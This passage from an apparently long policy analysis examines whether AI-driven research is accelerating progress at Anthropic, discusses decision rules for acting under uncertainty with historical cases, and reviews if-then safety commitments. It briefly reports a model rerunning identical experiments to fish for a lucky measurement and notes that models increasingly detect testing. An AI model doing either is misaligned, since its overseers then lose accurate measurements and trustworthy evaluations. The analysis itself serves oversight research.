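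For image-recognition software, Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought r for AI software was probably between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out some of the gains. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was also growing during the historical progress. Either outcome is possible within that range, and they estimated a 30% to 60% chance of self-sustaining acceleration if AI fully automates the research.

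### What could slow it down

The fixed supply of chips matters because researchers need chips to test their ideas. More efficient software reduces the computing power each test needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if only experiments near the size of the best models are informative, running more small ones won't help much. Researchers may also have found many past improvements by being the first to work with larger amounts of hardware, which they couldn't do with a fixed supply.

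Training a new model can also take months, however quickly researchers produce ideas. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an acceleration more than prevent it, because better algorithms can shorten the training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. But a developer who uses efficiency gains to shorten training has less left to improve the model, so the acceleration would be weaker.

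Unlike in this scenario, Anthropic's supply of chips is growing in 2026 and people still do much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Partial automation can still speed up research by freeing people for the tasks that AI can't do. If AI did 95% of the tasks, researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

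A speed-up caused by AI can also be temporary. Suppose that the total research done on AI software doubles every year, and software doubles with it. AI then makes researchers four times as productive, but never becomes more helpful than that. Software doubles 2.3 times in the first year, 1.4 times in the second and 1.2 times in the third. Progress slows because the researchers, though still four times as productive, have used up the easier ideas faster. To keep the pace up, AI has to become more and more helpful, a point Cotra makes about Anthropic.

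The trend line can stay straight even as AI provides more help, so Anthropic is too confident in treating the lack of a speed-up as good evidence that AI isn't accelerating progress.

### Anthropic's four reasons

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, its threshold for automated research was about AI doubling the pace of progress. In the system card, Anthropic gave four reasons why AI had not done so, even though the company's trend line had bent upwards.

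The most direct reason was that people had made the advances behind the model. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. It acknowledged that this was the reason it could least support in public, because the details were secret. The interviews covered only the gains the company could identify.

Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than they had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. These findings are weak evidence against a speed-up, because AI can make research much faster without discovering anything if carrying out plans used to take most of the time. Anthropic noted that it had examined only positive claims.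 The follow-up could therefore correct exaggerated contributions but would not find overlooked ones.

Another reason was that any AI help reflected in the slope came from models before Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's threshold concerned how much Mythos Preview would help build later ones. The company is right that its chart could not measure this, since widespread internal use had begun only six weeks before the announcement. But that doesn't mean the new model's contribution is small. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought the argument was backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

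The direct evidence about what Mythos Preview could contribute was mixed. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. But the model judged its own ideas poorly and was overconfident in its conclusions. In another case, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement.

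Anthropic judged mainly from daily experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It also surveyed 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6 and found that a similar survey provided little evidence about risk. Its objections included the small sample and the survey's framing, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from that model was very low, but criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

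### From productivity to progress

Anthropic's remaining reason was that making staff more productive does not speed up research by the same factor. Technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that a fourfold gain would less than double the overall pace of research, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

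Greenblatt made a similar calculation and got a very different result. He took the fourfold figure to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. His formula for the speed of research on AI software is

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The overall pace is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times the old one. To double the old pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

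The exponent on labour is uncertain. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they change the result a lot.

| Exponent on labour | Overall pace if staff work 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

With an exponent of 0.7, the survey's fourfold figure would already double the pace of progress. Anthropic's 40-fold requirement would hold only if the exponent were about 0.25, slightly below Greenblatt's range. At his central value of 0.55, a 40-fold speed-up of labour would make progress more than five times as fast.

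The two sides may have been measuring different things. Someone who says that AI makes them four times as productive may mean that last week's tasks would have taken four weeks without it. But people with AI also take on tasks that were not worth doing before, so losing it would set them back by less than a factor of four. Greenblatt doubted that the fourfold figure held by his own measure, and guessed that staff were working about 1.55 times as fast. By his formula, that raises the overall pace of progress by less than 20%.

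Anthropic's conclusion was therefore reasonable, even if its 40-fold estimate was not. But the conclusion depended on the survey overstating the benefit of AI, and Anthropic had said that the answers matched its own experience of the model. Greenblatt wrote that if the speed-up were truly fourfold, he would expect full automation of AI research much sooner. He asked Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and its own best estimate.

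### Can staff tell how much AI helps them?

In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers did tasks with or without AI, chosen at random for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

A second experiment, which METR began in August 2025, gave less reliable results. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the original study and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore probably understated the benefit of AI, which developers in the first experiment had overstated.

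The wording of the question also affects self-reports. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value.

Counts of AI's output have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That share doesn't measure how much faster research goes either. If AI took over 26% of a fixed list of tasks and changed nothing else, researchers could finish the list about 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, and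 the tasks it takes over may not be the ones holding up research.

By autumn, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain. By Greenblatt's formula, that would almost triple the overall pace of progress, but METR measured about a doubling. The staff may have been exaggerating, but Cotra offers another explanation. She calculates that AI would at first have had to speed up labour by 4 to 9 times to double the pace, and that it would now take perhaps 10 times because the remaining ideas are harder to find. However, she derives the 10-fold figure from the measured doubling, so it isn't independent evidence that AI caused the doubling.

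### How much of the speed-up was due to AI?

In November, METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If it is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not responsible. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause.

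The estimate also applies only to the present. Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR's findings therefore don't contradict Anthropic's claim in April that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. The speed-up could have begun with human research and continued because of AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. If AI helps researchers come up with and code more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. This computing power is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that Anthropic increased computing power for experiments in proportion to the help from AI. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect, which reduces AI's share from 80% to 44%. The weak point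 is that Tadepalli infers the increase in computing power from Anthropic's incentives.

Even with complete data, there would be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose AI increases research labour fourfold and computing power for experiments also increases fourfold, so that research goes four times as fast. If we count AI's contribution first, it raises the speed from 1 to 2.1, or 38% of the total gain. If we count the extra computing power first, AI raises the speed from 1.9 to 4, or 71% of the gain. AI may also be the reason the company bought the extra computing power, in which case it could arguably get all the credit.

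Whether these inputs can keep growing matters more for forecasting. A company can give researchers more of its existing chips only until it runs short of chips for training and customers. After that, it has to buy more. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

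### Should policy wait for an explanation?

The case for acting without knowing the cause is that people building safeguards have less time whatever it is. Suppose engineers start a one-year project at the end of the first fast year in the opening table. When they finish, the index will be 15 points above the old trend if the gain has run out, 30 if the cause lasts and 43 if there is a feedback loop. They are behind schedule in all three cases, so they can justify starting sooner.

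Establishing the cause could also take too long. METR published its estimate of the cause 13 months after the speed-up at Anthropic began, and despite METR's unusually good access, the estimate was still a guess. In the feedback-loop row of the table, the index gains its second 30 points in nine months and its third in less than seven. So waiting does the most harm if the cause is a feedback loop, which is also when the cause matters most. A policy that required proof of the cause would also depend on evidence that the company controls.

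Anthropic argues for looking at the cause because more staff or computing power could trigger a threshold based only on the overall pace. It wants to detect a feedback loop before the acceleration becomes extreme. The cause also affects which restrictions would work. Limits on using AI to do AI research would not slow progress that came from larger training runs. Tadepalli's analysis supports restricting computing power for research, which would make less sense if AI could speed up research without that computing power.

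The cause matters more for responses that take longer. For a law that takes two years instead of one, the three possible gaps above the old trend are 15, 45 and 100 points. Preparing for 100 points would be a large overreaction if the gain ran out after a year, and preparing for 15 would leave legislators far behind if there was a feedback loop.

It is therefore reasonable to start building safeguards and to test models more often once there is good enough evidence of a faster pace. Measures aimed specifically at a feedback loop can reasonably require evidence of AI's role as well. Evidence of AI's role may start to come sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on AI-led research and the use of computing power, and describes plans to give outside evaluators continuing access. With repeated measurements, evaluators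 could see whether AI's contribution was still growing, which a single estimate like the 80% can't show.

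## What do false alarms and late responses cost?

Better measurements would help, but governments and companies will have to make some decisions before they have them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. AI makes the dilemma worse because capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Developers also keep much of the evidence private, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

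The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting could make it impossible to prevent harm, for instance after "sudden leaps in AI capabilities". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted that warning in full. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* no longer mentions sudden leaps in its summary of the dilemma and emphasises how slowly evidence emerges. That emphasis applies better to a change in the rate of progress, since steady but faster progress can also move ahead of the evidence.

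In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers reject waiting for a problem to appear before fixing it when the harm would be severe. But they are willing to defer work on some other risks, because engineers can design safeguards much more easily once they know how a capability will arise. Deferring is safer if capabilities don't leap ahead without warning. The researchers think large jumps are unusual as long as inputs such as computing power grow continuously, though they accept that the overall pace may increase.

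### When is a response worth its cost?

Policymakers can choose among many responses, from an extra round of tests to a halt in training, and a cheap response needs less evidence than an expensive one. Let C be the cost of responding when the pace has not changed. Let L be the net loss from not responding when progress really is faster, which is the damage the response would have prevented minus what it would have cost. If p is the probability that progress is faster, responding wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and not responding loses p × L. Responding is therefore better when

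p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose tighter security costs 10 units and would prevent 40 units of damage if progress were faster. Then L is 30, and the threshold is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. When a response costs the same whether or not progress is faster, the threshold is its cost divided by the damage it would prevent. The table applies the rule to three responses with invented costs.

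| Response | Cost (C) | Damage prevented if progress is faster | Net loss from not responding (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 1 | 20 | 19 | 5% |
| Tighter security and reporting | 10 | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| Halt in training | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

In the earlier worked example, the first analyst's probability of a doubled rate was 6% after one surprising result, 29% after two and over 99% after three. This analyst would order extra testing at once, tighten security at eight months and halt training at 14 months. The analyst who started with a higher prior reached 26% after one result and 67% after two, and would take both expensive steps, tightening security and halting training, six months sooner.

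The same rule can end a response. If the second model had stayed just six points above the old line, the first analyst's probability would have fallen to 1.4%, and the extra testing could have stopped.

With a low threshold, many responses will be unnecessary. If analysts order extra testing whenever the probability is exactly 5%, the testing will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20, and the policy will still break even. A false alarm therefore doesn't prove the decision was a mistake.

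Disagreement about the stakes can matter more than disagreement about the evidence. Suppose two people agree on the probability that progress has sped up, but disagree about L for tighter security. One puts it at 300 instead of 30, which gives a threshold of about 3%, and would act after the first result. The other puts it at 3 and would still be waiting after the second result, because the threshold is then 77%.

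### The value of waiting

The rule so far applies only if the choice is now or never, but policymakers can often wait for another result. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied the similar choice of whether to develop a wild area. Development is permanent, but an area left alone can still be developed later. They showed that if people will learn more about the area's value, preserving it for now is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits shows.

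Suppose the owner of an area would earn 12 units by developing it, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 20 or nothing, with equal chances. If the owner has to decide now, development is better, because the expected value of preservation is only 10. If the owner can instead learn the true value by waiting a year, which would reduce the income from development by one unit, waiting is better. Half the time the owner keeps the area and gains 20, and half the time the owner develops it late and gains 11, for an average of 15.5, compared with 12 from developing now.

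Economists call the extra amount quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

For AI, this argument can favour either caution or delay, depending on which step is irreversible. Developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, but they can publish a withheld model later. That favours withholding it while testers learn more. But the response can also be irreversible. The OECD's example is equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Similarly, the owner of a purpose-built secure data centre may not recover the money if the threat turns out to be smaller than expected, which is a reason to wait before building one.

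The decision rule can include both effects. Suppose one more result, due in six months, will settle whether the pace has changed. Let c be the unrecoverable cost of responding now if the response proves needless, and let d be the net loss that a six-month delay would make permanent if progress is faster. Acting now is better when

p > c / (c + d)

The next table applies this to the halt in training, which costs 100 units over a year. If the company can lift the halt after six months and carry on as before, a needless halt costs 50. If its best staff leave or its customers sign long contracts elsewhere during the halt, it may lose the full 100.

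| | Delay causes little lasting harm (d = 20) | Delay makes the whole loss permanent (d = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Company can lift the halt after six months (c = 50) | 71% | 33% |
| Company can't undo the cost of the halt (c = 100) | 83% | 50% |

The threshold for the same halt ranges from 33% to 83%. It is lower when delay does permanent harm and higher when acting does. After two results, the first analyst, whose estimate is 29%, would wait in all four cases. The second, whose estimate is 67%, would halt training in the two cases where delay does permanent harm and wait in the other two.

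Waiting is only as valuable as the evidence it brings. If the next model comes out in three months and its score is too noisy to change the decision, the company has taken the risk of delay and learned almost nothing useful. Extra testing produces evidence as well as protection, so weighing its drawbacks against only the damage it prevents undervalues it.

### Do false alarms weaken the next warning?

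A needless response may also make people take the next warning less seriously. If this loss of trust adds 5 units to the cost of tighter security, C rises from 10 to 15 and the threshold rises from 25% to 33%. The first analyst, whose estimate is 29% after two results, would no longer act.

Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect in tornado warnings, which are frequent. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). That isn't necessarily too many under the decision rule. Taking shelter takes little effort and can save a life, so a 25% chance of a tornado easily justifies it. But people who have sheltered for nothing several times may stop doing it.

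*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other factors that affect casualties. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, but Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms. A factory inspector using CUSUM faces the same trade-off between false alarms and detection delay.

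Simmons and Sutter's data didn't include what people did when they heard a warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked about this in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

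Earlier survey research also found that people misjudged their county's false-alarm rate, but there the actual rate did predict how they responded. It also found wide disagreement about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado misses one town and hits the next, the warning may seem like a false alarm only in the first.

The evidence on tornadoes is mixed. Casualty figures measure what matters most, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the model did not control for. Surveys give more direct evidence of people's reasons, but they rely on what people remember and are willing to report. It seems plausible that false alarms cause a modest loss of trust, and it would be rash to assume they cause none.

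These results may not transfer well to AI. Households hear tornado warnings often and can respond in minutes. A response to faster AI progress would be rare, expensive and highly visible, and a few companies and government agencies would carry it out. One mistake could influence opinion for decades, as happened with a vaccination campaign in 1976.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It was similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed that it had infected more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes a deadline set by vaccine production. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished making that year's supply. If farmers slaughtered their roosters, as they usually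 did at that point, production could not restart for several months.

David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole population. The supporting memo argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". In the decision rule, this meant L was much larger than C. President Gerald Ford agreed, and Congress provided $137 million. The World Health Organization recommended waiting and watching, partly because many of its member states couldn't make enough vaccine.

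The American programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. In December, officials stopped the programme because too many vaccinated people seemed to be developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Investigators later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* mentions a reported 25 deaths.

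The health department commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg to review what had gone wrong. Their *Reflections* (1978) describes how one scientist explained the reasoning of the government's expert advisers. By this account, the advisers considered four possible outcomes, with or without a programme and with or without a pandemic, and saw only a pandemic without a programme as bad. They treated a needless programme as costing nothing, so C was zero. The threshold was therefore zero too, and any chance of a pandemic, however small, would have justified vaccinating everyone.

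Senior officials also refused to estimate the probability of a pandemic. They told the president that one was possible but its probability was unknown, and they were still saying so in the summer. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that this left Ford with no grounds for changing course, even though months had passed without another outbreak. An official who had said "10%" in March would have had to say in August whether the figure had fallen.

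The review's main criticism was that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. The government had to order the vaccine within about two weeks, but it could have decided later whether to give it to people. Neustadt and Fineberg would have started vaccination only after a signal everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. At the time, one of the expert advisers had suggested stockpiling the vaccine.

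The disagreement was largely about d, the harm from delay. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months if the virus had reappeared. Sencer and Millar write that officials feared the disease would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations.

Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from the vaccine's side effect at about one in two million, so vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone in advance would have saved half of them. Then, as a rough estimate, vaccinating in advance would have saved more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 100 / 25,000, or 0.4%. If a stockpile would have saved all but 5,000 of those 25,000 people, the threshold for vaccinating immediately would rise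 to about 2%.

Both thresholds are low, so the deaths from the side effect don't by themselves show that the programme was a mistake, and nobody knew about the side effect in March. The criticism is stronger for October, when vaccinations began. The virus had not reappeared for about eight months, so the probability of a pandemic must have been much lower than in the spring and might have fallen below the threshold.

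The programme also damaged the CDC's reputation. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion. Neustadt and Fineberg expected the public to suspect another false alarm the next time the agency promoted preventive medicine. In February 1977, a new health secretary dismissed Sencer. When an H1N1 pandemic began in 2009, officials were still publishing information about 1976 to reassure people that the new vaccine was safe.

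It is hard to tell how much of this damage came from the false alarm itself. Before vaccinations began, manufacturers demanded that the government cover injury claims, which made people think something was wrong with the vaccine. Three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and the press covered the deaths intensively, although investigators found no link to the vaccine. A needless campaign with no side effects and better communication might have done little harm to the agency's reputation.

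Sencer and Millar still believe that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. Sencer was defending his own decision, but the argument is reasonable if the response has few enough downsides. The counterargument is that officials could have had most of the protection with fewer downsides by making the vaccine and waiting to use it.

An AI company can separate preparation from use in the same way. After the first surprising result, when the probability of faster progress is still low, it can design stricter security, hire evaluators and agree on reporting rules, but leave the more disruptive restrictions until later. This works only if preparation shortens the delay, as a vaccine stockpile would have done in 1976.

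### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

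OpenAI was responding to what GPT-2 could do, and did not argue that progress had sped up. But its plan to withhold the model depended on an assumption about the pace of progress. The company expected language models to keep improving with more data and computing power, and it knew that other researchers could reproduce its work. Withholding the model could therefore only delay wide access to such models, and OpenAI wanted to use that time to study the risks and discuss rules for publication.

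OpenAI released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. The third, in August, was about half. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by then OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

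OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model may have prevented some misuse, so the fact that misuse was rare doesn't prove the caution was needless. OpenAI's partners had found that text from GPT-2 could be as credible as articles in The New York Times. But other groups also had the full model, and misuse remained rare, so GPT-2 probably wasn't very dangerous. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

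The decision was still defensible under the rule for acting. Withholding the model denied outside researchers access for nine months, but OpenAI could release it at any time and could not have undone a release. Each replication, however, reduced the benefit of continuing to withhold it. Once anyone could get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding this one would prevent almost no harm, so L would be close to zero and the threshold close to 100%.

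Anthropic similarly gave selected partners access first when it released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. But testers had already shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws, whereas the harms from GPT-2 were mostly hypothetical. A company that responds to a demonstrated ability has to guess less about the probability of harm.

### The call for a pause in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the international safety report. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a pause if developers refused.

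The letter described an out-of-control race among companies to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably predict. It assumed that stronger models would soon follow and that safety work could not catch up unless developers stopped. It did not estimate how fast capabilities were improving, and the method behind Epoch's capability index did not yet exist.

No leading developer announced a pause, but the highest score on Epoch's index barely rose for almost a year, between GPT-4 and the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. These early scores are uncertain, but they don't suggest rapid progress in the months after the letter. Progress then roughly doubled in speed. A six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, seven months before the date Epoch gives for that speedup and a year before the first reasoning models.

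Release dates don't show everything a pause would have affected. Companies were training the next generation of models in 2023, so a pause might have delayed the faster progress of 2024, though possibly by less than six months, because developers could have kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause. They could then have made up some of the lost time with larger training runs.

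An advocate of if-then commitments later argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one timed for when models approached dangerous capabilities. In the advocate's view, the earlier pause would have given researchers fewer opportunities to study more capable models and the world less time to learn about their risks, while barely reducing catastrophic risk.

A critic of if-then commitments also doubted that a short pause would have been useful by itself, and would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. Developers and governments that had already stopped training once would have known how to negotiate a pause and check that everyone was complying. The critic preferred to halt when AI reached roughly the level expected in early 2027.

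Both sides therefore thought a pause in 2023 would have had little direct benefit. In the decision rule, the critic's argument increases L, because a pause would have made a later response easier. The experience of 1976 suggests increasing C as well, because if developers had paused for six months and nothing alarming had happened, opponents could have cited that in later debates. Nobody paused, so there is no evidence about which effect would have been larger.

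## What do existing if-then commitments say about jumps and pace?

An if-then commitment lets a company decide in advance how to respond to an alarming result. Most current commitments depend on what a model can do. A few also depend on how fast AI is improving, but they differ widely in how much progress must speed up and in what the company must then do.

### Triggers that depend on capability

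Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on it. In his account, a company names a "tripwire" capability, tests its models for it, and holds back any model that has it until the matching safeguard is ready. This is a level trigger, meaning it fires when a model can do a stated thing, whether the model got there a year early or a year late.

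A level trigger works well for a single jump. Because Mythos Preview reliably exploited software flaws, Anthropic could restrict it without first working out whether progress had sped up. Pace still matters for the timing of tests, because a model can pass the tripwire between rounds. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the company acts when tests suggest the tripwire is near. If a company tests every six months and its models gain 15 points a year on the invented index, the buffer must be at least 7.5 points, or 13.5 to allow for a six-point jump as well. If the pace doubles, those figures become 15 and 21. Karnofsky's example commitment doesn't include widening the buffer when progress speeds up.

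Anthropic once had a commitment that partly adjusted for pace. From October 2024, it scheduled full tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after the main training. The company estimated at the time that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 35 = 0.39 years, or just under five months. If the pace doubled, the tests would happen twice as often, even if no one had noticed the change.

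Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubled, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before. However, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. This is the closest the policy comes to a rule about jumps, because a large enough step requires a new analysis however long the step took, though Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly".

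### How Anthropic's speed threshold changed

A rate trigger fires when progress exceeds a stated speed. Anthropic adopted one in October 2024, as part of a new threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The threshold would be crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Average growth in that period was about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. The calculation did not depend on the cause of the growth.

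In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy but kept the idea of compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous, according to Anthropic (2026), because it could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, five days before announcing Mythos Preview, the company specified that it meant the pace of progress. Technical staff surveyed about Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive. If the threshold had referred to productivity, that survey alone would have been evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

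Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. It now requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.
- The new pace is at least twice what the company would expect without significant AI help, and also at least twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over three or more model generations.
- Automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

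Models also cross the threshold if they reach a certain level of capability, where they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The July revision settled how to treat a case that Anthropic staff had been discussing, in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Suppose the fastest past pace was 15 points a year, and research has become so much harder that the pace without AI would now be 10. If AI raises it to 20, then AI has doubled the pace, but progress is only a third faster than its previous peak. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway feedback loop. This is a sensible reading of that goal, but it means AI could account for half of all progress without setting off the trigger.

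The recent trend gets steeper as AI speeds up research, and the new baseline avoids this problem. Using the fastest past pace creates a smaller problem, because chance makes the fastest of several periods look faster than it was. If three periods each had a true pace of 15 points a year, measured with an error of 3 points a year, the fastest would appear to be about 17.5 on average. Doubling that gives a threshold of 35 instead of 30.

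### What Anthropic has to do if it crosses the threshold

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

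For automated research, the industry recommendation is that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a hostile state nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan for itself includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic checks on how its models behave. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets that it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments".

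Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong safety case. If all competitors with comparable models can make strong safety cases, it must delay until it matches them. But if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither rule applies. This is realistic, since several companies release models of similar strength within months of each other. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

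Crossing the threshold does create one firm duty. If a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and its public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give an independent reviewer an almost complete version. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk small.

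### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then tighten its security.

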